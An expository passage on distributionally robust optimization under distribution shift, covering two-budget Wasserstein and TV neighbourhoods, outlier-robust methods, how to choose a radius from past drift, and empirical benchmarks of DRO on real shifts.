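Suppose that 90% of a traffic model's past errors were at most 5 km/h and 92% were at most 5.6 km/h. If every future error may grow by 0.5 km/h and 2% may also become arbitrarily large, the interval must extend 5.6 + 0.5 = 6.1 km/h on either side of the prediction to guarantee 90% coverage. If the share of arbitrarily large errors reaches 10%, no finite interval can guarantee that coverage unless errors have an upper limit.

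When a model's inputs shift, the local budget for the model's error is r times the error's Lipschitz constant, and the global budget stays the same. *When Environments Shift* (2026) applies both rules to safe planning.

Aolaritei and colleagues tested the method on classifiers of handwritten digits from MNIST and photographs from ImageNet, where the interval becomes a set of possible labels. To create a shift, they added random noise between −u and u to every pixel and gave a share p of the test images a wrong label. The mildest setting had u = 0.25 and p = 1%, and the harshest had u = 1 and p = 5%. Over 30 random splits of the data, the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell further below its 90% target as the shift grew, while the two-budget method kept valid coverage in every setting.

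They also tried a method based on the chi-square divergence, which allows only for changes in how often past kinds of outcome occur. It kept its coverage too, but they had to tune its radius by hand for each setting. Its label sets were about as large as the two-budget method's on ImageNet and significantly larger on MNIST.

The comparison somewhat favours the two-budget method, because the researchers created the shift themselves and could set s to the known share of wrong labels. To set r, they multiplied the noise by 2 instead of by the model's Lipschitz constant, which their theory uses but which gave a very loose bound. The factor of 2 turned out to be enough. The experiments show that the method can work well, but the theorem doesn't guarantee coverage for budgets chosen this way.

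A third dataset, iWildCam, contains photographs of wild animals, with test images from cameras in new places. Nobody knew the right budgets, so Aolaritei and colleagues tried values of r from 0 to 2 and of s from 0 to 2%. Many combinations reached 90% coverage, because a larger local budget could make up for a smaller global one. The smallest label sets with that coverage contained about seven of the 182 possible labels. Finding these combinations required the correct labels of the test images, which a user would not have in advance.

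### A Wasserstein ball that ignores a few outliers

The Lévy–Prokhorov model limits how far each ordinary sample can move, which is too strict if ordinary movements vary a lot. Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee (2023), in *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO*, instead limit the average movement, as the usual Wasserstein distance does, after setting aside a share s of the samples:

W^s(μ, ν) = inf over μ′ with TV(μ, μ′) ≤ s of W(μ′, ν).

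In the cake example, this distance is about 10 cents for s = 3% but about $1.10 for s = 2%, because 1% of customers still drop from $100 to nothing. Setting the global budget slightly too low can therefore require a much larger local budget.

In their model, an adversary corrupts the records within these two budgets, and the future follows the clean distribution. The decision-maker applies DRO to a ball around the corrupted records. To keep the worst case finite for unbounded losses, Nietert and colleagues assume that the clean data satisfy a condition, such as having a variance of at most 1 in every direction, and consider only distributions that satisfy it.

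Suppose each record contains d numbers, and let L be the Lipschitz constant of the best decision's loss. For the order-1 distance, the regret on the clean distribution is then at most a constant times

L × (r + √(ds)).

The clean distribution lies in the ball, so the chosen decision's clean loss can't exceed its worst-case loss. That in turn can't exceed the best decision's worst-case loss. The regret is therefore at most the amount by which the best decision's loss can rise within the ball. Only the best decision's loss needs a limited slope.

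By the slope rule, local movements add about L × r. The other term comes from the limit on variance, which is at most 1 in each of d directions. The average squared distance from the mean is therefore at most d, so a share s of the samples can lie at most √(d/s) from the mean on average. Moving them that far changes the average loss by about L × s × √(d/s) = L√(ds). With 25 numbers per record (d = 25), a global budget of 1% adds 0.5L, five times as much as a local budget of 0.1.

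Nietert and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this rate in general. But if the best decision's loss depends on only k weighted sums of the data, k replaces d in the formula. In linear regression with one outcome, the loss depends only on the prediction error, so k is 1 and the 1% contributes 0.1L instead of 0.5L.

With only n past samples of d numbers each, r must also cover the sampling error. The standard bound on that error shrinks only like n^(−1/d), so when d = 10, halving the bound takes about a thousand times as much data.

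Their main experiment used linear regression with nine inputs and one outcome per record. They raised 90% of the outcomes by 0.1. In the other 10% of records, they multiplied the inputs by 8 and the outcome by −64. They averaged results over 20 runs, with sample sizes from 10 to 100. The method had low regret when they set s to the true share of 10% or to twice that, and it outperformed ordinary Wasserstein DRO. They note that in some simple regression problems, this kind of corruption can make the regret of ordinary Wasserstein DRO arbitrarily large.

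### Cleaning the records first

A decision-maker could instead clean the records and then use ordinary methods. In their 2024 work on local and global corruption, Nietert and colleagues study an adversary who replaces a share s of the samples and moves the others by r on average. Replacements can ruin the mean and small movements can distort the median, so a good estimator must remove the outliers and then average what remains.

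Ideally, it would delete a small share of the records so that the rest lie as close as possible, in order-2 Wasserstein distance, to a distribution with a variance of at most 1 in every direction. Since this search is computationally intractable, their algorithm looks for excess variance instead:

1. Find every direction in which the variance of the records exceeds a threshold, and add up the excesses.
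2. If the total is small enough, stop and keep the remaining records.
3. Otherwise, score each record by its squared distance from the mean in those directions.
4. Among the records with the highest scores, delete each one with a probability proportional to its score, and start again.

Small average movements can still cause a large variance if a few samples move a long way. The proof therefore treats the share t of samples that moved furthest as additional outliers. Each of the others moved by at most r/t, so their average squared movement is at most r²/t. If r and t are both 0.01, this bound is 0.01, which hardly affects the variance.

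Nietert and colleagues measure the result by how well the cleaned records match the clean distribution when we look at any k weighted sums of the data (in perpendicular directions). With a probability of at least two thirds, the Wasserstein error is at most a constant times

√(ks) + r + k√d × n^(−1/max(k, 2)),

apart from logarithmic factors in the last term. The first term comes from outliers that the algorithm can't distinguish from ordinary variation. The second is unavoidable because an adversary can shift the whole record by r without leaving a trace. The third is sampling error. With k = 1, the bound also covers the mean. If s and r are both 0.01 and the record is very long, the error is about 0.11, ignoring constants. No estimator can reduce the first two terms by more than a constant factor.

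The cleaned records can then be the centre of an ordinary Wasserstein ball. For losses that depend on only k weighted sums, the radius needs to cover only the k-dimensional error, even if the full clean distribution lies outside the ball. For example, if each record has ten numbers and the loss depends on two weighted sums, a hundred times as much data reduces the sampling term tenfold, whereas a rate of n^(−1/10) would reduce it by only about 37%.

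### Corrupted records and a different future

In the two models of Nietert and colleagues, only the records are corrupt. The baker with a suspicious record of 90 loaves may also face changing demand in the neighbourhood. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* sets a separate limit on each problem. An adversary inspects the clean records and replaces a share s of them, and the future distribution lies within an order-1 Wasserstein radius r of the clean distribution.

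The method applies to linear models with a convex loss of limited slope, such as the absolute error of a forecast. As the last section explained, the worst-case loss of such a model over a Wasserstein ball is its average loss plus a penalty on large coefficients. The penalty takes care of the future shift, so the remaining task is to minimise a penalised average even though some records are false. The algorithm starts with all coefficients at zero and repeats three steps:

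1. Multiply each record's inputs by a weight that reflects how strongly its error should change the coefficients, and estimate the average of the results with a method that resists outliers.
2. Use this average and the penalty to update the coefficients.
3. Update the weights to match the new coefficients.

The weights are bounded because the slope of the loss is bounded. The weighted inputs of the clean records therefore still have bounded variance, which the robust average requires.

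The final model's worst-case loss exceeds the lowest possible one by at most a constant times

σ × L × |w*| × √s,

where σ limits the standard deviation of the clean inputs in any direction, L is the Lipschitz constant of the loss and |w*| is the length of the best coefficient vector. Reducing the share of false records from 4% to 1% halves this bound. The number of inputs doesn't appear in it, although the algorithm needs more records when there are more inputs.

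The paper also criticises using outlier-robust Wasserstein DRO on corrupted records. As r shrinks to zero, that method comes close to minimising the average loss over the fraction 1 − s of records with the largest losses. A baker who orders 65 loaves and sets s to 10% would therefore ignore the day when customers wanted exactly 65, which caused no loss, and keep the suspicious 90. The optimistic rule in the last section discarded the 90 instead.

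This is a fair description of what the method minimises, but the guarantee that Nietert and colleagues prove still holds, because the clean distribution lies in the ball. The result is the same excessive caution as in the last section, because the method allows for new outliers when the only outliers are in the past data.

### What the second budget costs

A neighbourhood with two budgets contains both of the single-budget neighbourhoods, so its guarantees can't be better than theirs. A user who allows for both kinds of shift and meets only one has wider intervals than necessary. In the traffic example, the interval extends 6.1 km/h on either side when it allows for both, compared with 5.5 km/h if errors can only grow slightly and 5.6 km/h if only a few can be arbitrarily bad.

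Choosing two budgets is also harder than choosing one, even for someone who knows both distributions exactly. The change in the cake example fits a local budget of 10 cents and a global budget of 3%, but it also fits a local budget of $100 and a global budget of zero, so the seller has to decide which movements count as small. For outlier-robust Wasserstein DRO, Nietert and colleagues show that a user can get a valid guarantee from upper limits on the budgets and the variance, but the guarantee is weak if those limits are high. To match the guarantee available with known budgets, the user must know r and either s or the variance limit, at least to within a constant factor.

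The extra computation varies greatly between methods. For a prediction interval, you only look up a different quantile and add a number. Outlier-robust Wasserstein DRO first estimates the mean robustly, then solves an optimisation problem with extra variables for every record. Its efficient version works only if the loss is the maximum of finitely many concave functions. The method that handles both corrupted records and a future that differs from the past computes a new robust average at every step. Its guarantee doesn't cover neural networks, because their losses are not convex in their coefficients.

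## Can past data show which distance and radius to use?

The budgets of 10 cents and 3% in the last section came from someone who knew exactly how customers would change. A real seller has only records. If the seller draws a ball around those records, its radius must cover two distances, because for each of the three distances

distance(records, future) ≤ distance(records, historical distribution) + distance(historical distribution, future).

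The first term on the right is sampling error, which shrinks as records accumulate. The second is the shift, which collecting more past records does not reduce.

In much of the literature on DRO, the radius is chosen to cover sampling error alone. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, assume that future cases follow the historical distribution, and compute a radius large enough for the ball to contain that distribution with, say, 95% confidence. This radius tends to zero as the sample grows. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, point out that DRO with a vanishing radius reduces overfitting but does little to protect against a sizeable shift. For example, if a bakery has sold exactly 50 loaves on each of 10,000 days and will sell 51 a day from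 now on, a Wasserstein ball around its sales records excludes the future distribution whenever the radius is below 1.

### How closely can data measure each distance?

The Kolmogorov distance is the easiest to measure. For n independent samples from a distribution function F, with sample version Fₙ,

P( sup over x of |Fₙ(x) − F(x)| > t ) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nt²).

Dvoretzky, Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved a bound of this form in 1956, and Massart found the constants in 1990. *A short proof of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality* (2024) notes that nobody can improve on Massart's result. Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives t = √(ln(40) / (2n)). With 1,000 samples, t is about 0.043, so with 95% confidence the sample curve lies within 0.043 of the true one everywhere. With 100,000 samples, t is about 0.004.

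The bound needs no assumption about the shape of F. If a seller also expects a Kolmogorov shift of up to 0.02, the total radius is 0.063 with 1,000 records and 0.024 with 100,000, and more records can't bring it below 0.02. *A uniform Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality* (Bartl and Mendelson, 2023) studies when a similar bound holds for many summaries of the data at once, such as every weighted total of a shop's bread, cakes and rolls.

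Bounding the Wasserstein distance requires knowing how far outcomes can spread. At any point x, the sample share Fₙ(x) has a standard deviation of at most 1/(2√n). The Wasserstein distance is the area between the sample and true cumulative distribution curves, so over a range of width M it averages at most M/(2√n). With 1,000 days of data and demand between 0 and 100 loaves, this average is at most 1.6 loaves. Multiplying the Kolmogorov bound by M gives a limit of 4.3 loaves with 95% confidence.

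Without a cap on demand or some other limit on extreme values, records give no such guarantee. A type of day that occurs once in 10,000 days has about a 90% chance of being absent from a 1,000-day record. If customers want 10 million loaves on such days, a record that contains none of them is about 1,000 loaves from the true distribution in Wasserstein distance. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn exclude such cases by assuming that the probability of extreme outcomes falls exponentially with their size.

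As the last section noted, the Wasserstein sampling error shrinks only like n^(−1/m) when each of the n records contains m numbers (for m greater than 2). The error is small only if most possible outcomes lie close to some past record. It takes on the order of 1,000 records for three products, and a million for six, before most outcomes have a past record within about a tenth of the range.

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn find their own formula for the radius too cautious in practice and recommend choosing the radius by cross-validation, which tests several values on data held back from training. Li and colleagues avoid the slow rate by requiring accuracy only in average costs, which is all a decision-maker needs, rather than in the whole distribution. The error in average costs shrinks like 1/√n regardless of the number of products.

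Total variation is the hardest of the three to estimate from past data. As the second section explained, a finite record is always at a TV distance of 1 from a continuous distribution. Two records drawn from the same continuous distribution are also almost always at a distance of 1 from each other, because they almost never share a value. No other test solves the problem either. Suppose one distribution is uniform over an interval and another is uniform over a trillion points chosen at random from that interval. Their TV distance is 1, but a thousand draws from one look just like a thousand draws from the other.

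Data can still show that a TV distance is large, because it is never smaller than the Kolmogorov distance. Showing that it is small requires more structure, such as a short list of possible outcomes. With k outcomes, the TV distance between n samples and their source averages at most ½√((k − 1)/n). This bound is about 0.03 for 1,000 customers and five kinds of cake, and about 0.16 for 1,000 days and every whole number of loaves from 0 to 100.

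### Comparing two past periods

Suppose a mill has records of 1,000 flour sales from each of two years. In the first year, the sales run from 45.01 to 55.00 kg in steps of 10 grams. In one possible second year, every sale is 1 kg larger. In another, ten sales of about 50 kg become sales of 500 kg and the rest stay the same.

| Change | TV | Kolmogorov | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every sale rises by 1 kg | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.0 kg |
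| Ten sales rise from about 50 to 500 kg | 0.01 | 0.01 | 4.5 kg |

The first change is ten times as large as the second in Kolmogorov distance, but less than a quarter as large in Wasserstein distance. The TV distance for the first change depends on how precisely the mill weighs its flour. If every sale had risen by 1.003 kg, no new weight would match an old one and the TV distance would be 1, but the other two distances would hardly change.

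The mill should also check whether chance could explain these numbers. Two samples of 1,000 from the same distribution differ by more than 0.061 in Kolmogorov distance at most 5% of the time. A Kolmogorov test would therefore detect the first change and miss the second. *One and two sample Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz-Massart type inequalities for differing underlying distributions* (2024) extends this kind of bound to samples from different distributions. By chance alone, the Wasserstein distance between the two years would average about 0.14 kg, well below both values in the table. Counting the 500 kg sales also reveals the second change, because if such sales were equally likely in both years, all ten would fall in the second year only about one time in a thousand.

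A plot of matching quantiles separates the two patterns better than any single distance. The mill sorts both years' sales and plots each value from one year against the value of the same rank in the other. If nothing has changed, the points lie near the diagonal.

When every sale rises by 1 kg, the points form a line parallel to the diagonal and 1 kg above it. This suggests using a Wasserstein distance, of infinite order if the mill believes that no sale will ever move much further than the rest. If the cause is known and permanent, such as a larger sack, the mill can do better by adding 1 kg to its old records and using the radius only for the remaining uncertainty.

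When ten sales jump to 500 kg, the points follow the diagonal up to about 50 kg, stay 0.1 kg above it up to 54.9 kg, and then jump to 500 kg for the last ten. This suggests a TV radius of at least 0.01, or the two budgets of the last section if the other sales also vary a little. The plot matches the ten 500 kg sales with the ten largest sales of the first year, so it can't show that they used to be near 50 kg. Only customers' names would show which sales changed.

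If the points lie on a line through the origin that is steeper than the diagonal, all sales grew by the same percentage, so a Wasserstein radius would fit better on a logarithmic scale. If the points are far from the diagonal only where sales are sparse, a Kolmogorov radius may describe the change well, because it limits how far values can move in rank.

Şen, Selvi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, also match the neighbourhood to the type of fault in the data. They suggest a TV ball for outliers, with the share of outliers as its radius; an infinite-order Wasserstein ball for bounded measurement noise; and an order-2 Wasserstein ball for samples from a shifted distribution. They keep only the distributions that lie in every source's ball when several sources describe the same future.

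### Setting a radius from past drift

A mill with more than two years of records can measure every change from one year to the next. If the Wasserstein distances were 0.6, 1.0, 0.4 and 0.8 kg, the mill might use the largest, 1 kg, as its radius for next year. For the year after, it would need 2 kg, because two changes in the same direction add up.

The same reasoning makes old records less useful, since they have had more time to become outdated. Discarding them, however, increases the sampling error. Keehan, Anderson and Wiesemann (2026), in *Don't Look Back in Anger*, a paper they first posted in 2025, work out the best compromise for Wasserstein DRO. They assume one independent observation per period and let the permitted distance grow with age, whereas Besbes and colleagues allow every past sample the same radius. The distribution behind an observation that is a periods old may lie up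 to

ρ · a^η

from that of the next period, where η is between 0 and 1. The exponent is 1 if the distribution can move by ρ in every period, always in the same direction. An exponent of one half suits an average that wanders at random, because its typical displacement grows like the square root of time.

Their method gives each past observation a weight and draws a ball of radius ε around the weighted record. Two quantities decide how likely the ball is to contain the next distribution. One is the effective sample size, 1/Σwₜ², which is the number of equally weighted observations that would have the same sampling error. The other is D, the weighted average of the permitted drifts. For the order-1 distance, the best weights maximise

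(effective sample size) × (ε − D)².

If drift grows steadily with age, the solution is a triangular weighting. An observation of age a has weight proportional to ε/ρ − a, which falls to zero at age ε/ρ.

If a bakery's demand can drift by 0.1 loaves a day and the radius is 3 loaves, the weights fall in a straight line over the last 29 days, giving an effective sample of about 22 days and an average drift of about 1.03 loaves. The best equally weighted window covers the last 20 days, which gives an effective sample of 20 days and a slightly larger average drift of 1.05 loaves. Keehan and colleagues prove that triangular weights achieve at least 98% of the best value of this product, or of its counterpart for higher orders, whenever η times the Wasserstein order is between 1 and 2.

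If the distribution drifts steadily, more history cannot reduce the radius below a certain size. On a scale where outcomes range from 0 to 1, h days of records give a sampling error of roughly 1/√h and a drift of roughly ρh, where ρ is the daily drift. The two are equal when h = ρ^(−2/3), and the radius is then about ρ^(1/3). If the daily drift is a thousandth of the range, the bakery would use about 100 days and a radius of about a tenth of the range, ignoring constants. If the drift were eight times slower, it could use four times as many days and half the radius.

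These formulas take ρ as known. In their experiments, Keehan and colleagues chose ρ and ε together by testing candidate pairs on simulated demand from 1,000 consumers whose preferences drifted at random over 100 periods. For each pair, they placed orders for the last 30 periods using only earlier data. They then used the pair with the lowest total cost to place one final order.

SAA did best when there was little drift, but the weighted method had the lowest costs when drift was moderate or strong. For ten products, it beat exponential smoothing, a standard way of giving older data less weight, by about 11% at one level of drift and 15% at a higher one. The simulated preferences kept drifting at the same rate through the final period, and replaying the past should work best under that condition.

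### When only the size or the direction is known

Some decision-makers have partial information from other sources about how the future will differ from the past. For example, a retailer may expect demand to rise without knowing by how much. Li and colleagues compare how DRO and a newer method, robust satisficing, use such information.

In robust satisficing, the user names an acceptable cost τ instead of a radius. The method then looks for the decision with the smallest number k such that, for every distribution P,

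expected cost under P ≤ τ + k × W(P, records).

The user thus accepts a somewhat higher loss on past data in exchange for a loss that rises more slowly as the future moves away from the past. Of the two demand forecasting models in the sixth section, A had the lower average error, 5 loaves against 5.4, but B was half as sensitive to errors in the temperature readings. With a target of 5.5 loaves, both models qualify and the method selects B, but with a target of 5.2 only A qualifies. DRO also switches from A to B when its radius passes 0.4 degrees.

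For each method, Li and colleagues derive an upper bound on regret. Apart from terms that are similar for both, the bounds are:

- DRO: L × (distance from the future distribution to the ball) + a penalty for caution
- robust satisficing: k × (distance from the future to the historical distribution) + the extra cost accepted on past data

Here L is the Lipschitz constant of the loss, and k is never larger than L.

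If the size of the shift is known but its direction is not, DRO has the better bound. A ball with that radius contains the future distribution, so the first term disappears, while the corresponding term for robust satisficing remains. If the direction is known and the user must guess the size, robust satisficing has the better bound when the guess is far too small, specifically when

(guessed distance) / (true distance) ≤ 1 − k/L.

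If k is half of L, for example, the guess must be at most half the true distance. When the guess is correct or too large, neither method has the better bound in general.

A better bound doesn't guarantee a better decision, so Li and colleagues also ran simulations. In the first, a shop stocked two products, and demand moved by a known distance in 500 random directions. DRO generally cost less than robust satisficing, which did worse overall than SAA. This version of DRO considered only normal distributions with shifted means. With an unrestricted order-1 ball and no cap on demand, DRO would have placed the same order as SAA, as the sixth section explained.

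In the second, ten stores ordered stock before an increase in demand and could buy more later at an emergency price of 30 a unit. Robust satisficing cost less than DRO when the guessed increase was far too small. When the guess was too large and early stock was priced at 5 a unit, DRO led the stores to order far too much and cost more than robust satisficing. With early stock at 20 a unit, robust satisficing cost more.

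### Testing a radius on held-out data

How someone splits the data determines which changes a trial can test. If the mill holds back a random fifth of its sales, that fifth has the same distribution as the rest, so the radius that does best on it guards only against sampling error. Holding back the latest periods, as Keehan and colleagues did, tests a radius against drift that has already happened.

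Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, create an artificial shift when the data contain no real one. They train image classifiers on data with rare groups, such as waterbirds photographed on land, and use infinite-order Wasserstein balls to allow for changes within each group. Their procedure for setting the radius is:

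1. Arrange the images in each group along a line so that similar ones are close together, using a method called t-SNE.
2. Hold back the 20% at one end and train on the other 80% with several radii. Then do the same with the other end.
3. Keep the radius that gives the highest accuracy on the rare group's held-out images.

Long-beaked waterbirds were common at one end of the line and short-beaked ones at the other, so in each trial the classifier had to recognise birds unlike those it was trained on.

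Jo and colleagues then tested the method on a change that was absent from the data used in the procedure. The waterbirds on land in the training data were all waterfowl, such as mallards, and those in the test data were all seabirds, such as gulls. The method's accuracy on the worst group was 93.7%, compared with 91.7% for a method that allows only for changes in the groups' proportions. In a harder test on photographs of faces, where the blond men wore glasses only in the test data, the accuracies were 72.1% and 59.8%, respectively.

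The results are encouraging, but each group's radius is a tuned constant divided by the square root of the group's size, which is odd for a radius meant to protect against shift. With the same constant, a hundred times as many photographs of mallards would shrink the radius to a tenth, even though mallards and gulls would differ as much as before.

### Do shifts themselves recur?

Past changes are evidence about future ones only if such changes recur. The mill that sets its radius to the largest change on record relies on this. If next year's change is as likely to be the largest as any of the k past changes, it exceeds them all with probability 1/(k + 1). Ten years of records contain nine changes, so the radius would be too small one time in ten. Reducing this to one in twenty would take twenty years of records. Selling more flour each year would let the mill measure each change more precisely,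 but would not increase the number of changes on record.

The baker in the first section assumed that demand would hold steady. A baker who sets the radius from past drift assumes instead that demand will keep changing in the same way, which can also be wrong. Past sales can't confirm this assumption, because a bakery whose demand is about to collapse may have the same records as one whose demand will drift gently for years. If the baker knows that a supermarket will open next door, the effect of such openings on other bakeries is a better guide to the radius than ten uneventful years of the shop's own sales.

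## Which real shifts do none of the three describe well?

Suppose 90% of a cake seller's customers are locals who would pay up to $20, and the other 10% are tourists who would pay up to $40. A railway station opens nearby, and tourists become 40% of all customers. No local or tourist has changed what they would pay, but the new distribution of what customers would pay is far from the old one, at 0.3 in TV and Kolmogorov distance and $6 in Wasserstein distance.

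Any ball that contains this harmless change in the mix of locals and tourists also contains harmful changes. If the mix were the only thing that could change, a price of $20 would guarantee revenue of $20 per customer, because everyone would pay it. Over a TV or Kolmogorov ball of radius 0.3, no price guarantees more than $14 per customer, because 30% of customers might stop buying. Over a Wasserstein ball of radius $6, the best guarantee is about $4, at a price of about $9.

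### Changes in the mix of groups

A subpopulation shift is a change in the proportions of fixed groups. In *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, Kim, Jo and Chae (2026) simulated one for TabPFN, a model pretrained to make predictions from tables of data. Two groups each made up 45% of the training data and two others 5% each, but all four were equally common in the test data. TabPFN's accuracy averaged about 66% across the groups but was about 31% on the worst one.

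The TV distance between those two mixes can reach 0.4. As the sixth section showed, a TV radius of 0.4 adds 40 percentage points to every classifier's worst-case error rate, so this worst-case measure gives no reason to prefer a classifier that does better on small groups.

A method called Group DRO replaces the ball with the set of all mixtures of the known groups. A model's loss on a mixture is a weighted average of its losses on the groups, so it is highest when the mixture consists entirely of the model's worst group. Group DRO therefore trains the model to minimise its highest group loss. For the cake seller, it gives the $20 guarantee.

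### Divergence balls

A seller who can't list the groups could assume instead that existing kinds of customer will become more or less common, and that no new kinds will appear. Divergence balls express this assumption. For a historical distribution P and a future distribution Q, a divergence has the form

D(Q‖P) = Σ over x of P(x) · f( Q(x) / P(x) ).

The ratio Q(x)/P(x) is 4 if outcome x becomes four times as common. Choosing f(t) = t ln t gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and f(t) = (t − 1)² gives the chi-squared divergence. Both are infinite if Q gives any probability to an outcome that never occurs under P.

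When the tourists arrive, the new distribution of customers has a chi-squared divergence from the old one of 0.9 × (0.6/0.9 − 1)² + 0.1 × (0.4/0.1 − 1)² = 1. A price of $20 still guarantees $20 per customer over a ball of that radius, because no distribution in the ball includes customers who would pay less.

Over the bakery's ten days of demand, an order of 65 loaves cost 19 a day on average. In the worst future within a chi-squared radius of 0.1, it costs about 25.3 a day, mainly because the share of days with a demand of 90 loaves rises from 10% to about 19%. No chi-squared radius, however large, allows a day with a demand of 91 loaves. By contrast, a Wasserstein radius of one loaf allows the 90-loaf days to become 100-loaf days, but turning half of the 50-loaf days into 90-loaf days would take a radius of 4 loaves.

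Divergence balls have a weakness too. A chi-squared radius of 1 allows any tenth of past cases to become 40% of future cases, whether or not those cases have anything in common. If a classifier is wrong on 10% of past cases, its error rate in the worst future in the ball is 40%. This rate depends only on the past error rate, so ranking classifiers by their worst case gives the same order as SAA. The ranking can change only for losses that distinguish between degrees of error.

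### Clues that stop working

A spurious correlation links the right answer to a feature that does not determine it. The standard example is Waterbirds, a set of images of birds pasted onto backgrounds of water or land. The correlation between bird and background is 95% in the training data, according to *When Are Learning Biases Equivalent?* (2025). A classifier can do well on that data by using the background, but it fails on waterbirds shown on land.

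If 95% of birds have their usual background in the past and 50% do in the future, the TV distance is 0.45. The Wasserstein distance depends on how we compare pictures. Suppose we use the share of pixels that change, the background fills 80% of each picture, and labels must stay the same. Changing 45% of the backgrounds then gives a distance of 0.45 × 0.8 = 0.36, while replacing the bird in every picture gives only 0.2. A Wasserstein ball large enough to include the background shift therefore also includes a future in which every photograph labelled "waterbird" shows a landbird, and vice versa, so a classifier that recognised birds perfectly would always be wrong.

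In Jo and colleagues' experiments on Waterbirds, plain training reached an average accuracy of 97.3%, weighted by the training proportions, so a TV radius of 0.45 guarantees only that the model's error rate will be at most 47.7%. Its accuracy on the worst group was 62.6%, so its error rate can't exceed 37.4% if the four groups stay as they are and only their proportions change. Group DRO raised the worst group's accuracy to 90.6% but lowered the average to 92.7%, so it is nearly five percentage points less accurate than plain training if the backgrounds keep their old pattern.

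### Changes in how outcomes depend on inputs

The lecture slides *Language for Distribution Shifts* (2025) give the average rent for a one-bedroom flat as $1,050 in Pittsburgh and $3,075 in Manhattan. A model given the number of bedrooms but not the city receives the same input in both places but needs to predict different rents. Researchers call this concept shift, or outcome shift, to distinguish it from a change in the inputs alone.

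If every flat rented for its city's average, the total-variation distance between the two cities' rents would be 1 and the Wasserstein distance would be $2,025. A Wasserstein ball of that radius around Pittsburgh's rents also contains a future in which every flat is free.

For yes-or-no outcomes with unchanged inputs, the TV distance is the average absolute change in the probability of a "yes". It is small if few answers change, but a TV neighbourhood that includes such a shift also allows the same share of answers to change anywhere. The Wasserstein distance depends on how far apart "yes" and "no" are set. If they are set infinitely far apart to rule out changed answers, as in adversarial training, any change in the overall share of "yes" answers makes the Wasserstein distance infinite.

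### New categories

Suppose a bakery's checkout camera recognises loaves, rolls and cakes, and the bakery starts selling pretzels, which make up 3% of sales. If the other products keep their relative shares, the TV distance is 0.03, and the camera's error rate can rise by at most three percentage points. TV describes the size of this shift well, but the TV ball of radius 0.03 contains every other way to replace 3% of sales, so it can't help the developers prepare for pretzels. If pretzels became 40% of sales, the guarantee would be almost useless, because it would allow the error rate to rise by up to 40 points.

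The Wasserstein distance is small only if pretzels are rare or are similar to existing products in the chosen features. The KL and chi-squared divergences are infinite even if only one in a million items the bakery sells is a pretzel.

The past data don't relate appearance to product for pretzels, so researchers can't say how that relation has changed. Chen and Xia (2026) show in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* that the existing definition of concept shift fails when past and future inputs don't cover the same range. They propose a new definition based on optimal transport, the theory behind the Wasserstein distance, and estimate the size of the shift from samples.

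### Why the worst case can be implausible

The worst case in a ball is the distribution on which the model performs worst. Real shifts have causes, such as a new station or a different language, and these rarely single out the examples that a particular model handles worst.

A Wasserstein ball can also include distributions that break the links between variables. If a lender's records list age and years of work, small movements in each can produce a 20-year-old who has worked for ten years. The distance also depends on the units. If it is the sum of the changes in age and income, measured in years and dollars, changing someone's age by ten years counts as much as changing their income by $10. If income is in thousands of dollars, the same ten years count as much as $10,000. Rescaling every variable to have the same spread avoids such extremes, but it is still an assumption about which changes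 are equally likely.

In *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, Namkoong used US census data to compare the worst-case distribution from distributionally robust optimization (DRO) with the real target states, and found that they did not match. Training tree-based models on the worst-case distribution from a KL ball sharply reduced overall accuracy in the target states. On one task, predicting who has public health insurance, it improved the result for the worst of 50 states.

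### What happens under real shifts?

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, compared 22 methods on five datasets of census and traffic records, with more than 86,000 model configurations. They also estimated how much of each loss of accuracy came from an outcome shift:

1. Train a classifier to tell past inputs from future ones.
2. Use its probabilities to reweight both datasets towards the inputs they share.
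3. Compare the model's loss on the two reweighted datasets. Their inputs now have the same distribution, so any difference comes from the outcomes.

The rest of the accuracy loss comes from changes in the inputs. The table's last column shows how well a straight line predicts future accuracy from past accuracy across the configurations, where 1 is a perfect fit.

| Shift | Accuracy lost (percentage points) | Share from outcome shift | Fit (R²) |
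|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Taxi data, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Traffic accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, mostly younger to mostly older people (constructed) | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

Outcome shifts accounted for most of the loss in 87% of the 169 pairs of places or times where performance fell by more than eight points. Liu and colleagues suggest that missing variables are the main cause. In the Puerto Rico example, adding a language variable cut the loss from 10.3 points to 2.1. A larger radius would not have supplied that information. Such shifts are less common in image recognition, because a photograph usually contains the information needed to label it.

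DRO did not do significantly better than plain training in these tests, and its results varied widely with its settings. In a further analysis of 10,000 DRO models, Namkoong found that the type of model mattered much more than the neighbourhood. Tree-based models did best, and changing the distance or radius had different effects from task to task.

Other benchmarks also give little support to specialised methods. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) cites a large study in which no existing algorithm significantly outperformed carefully implemented plain training on standard tests of generalisation to new domains. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) cites a similar result for predicting deaths across hospitals.

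Improving ordinary accuracy may help more, at least when outcome shifts are mild. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) concluded that this would likely raise accuracy under shift too. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) found the same relation in nine newer pretrained models on three real datasets, although all nine lost performance under shift, by 0.003 to 0.060. The last column of the table suggests that this relation weakens when outcomes change. In the accident data, past accuracy barely predicted future accuracy.

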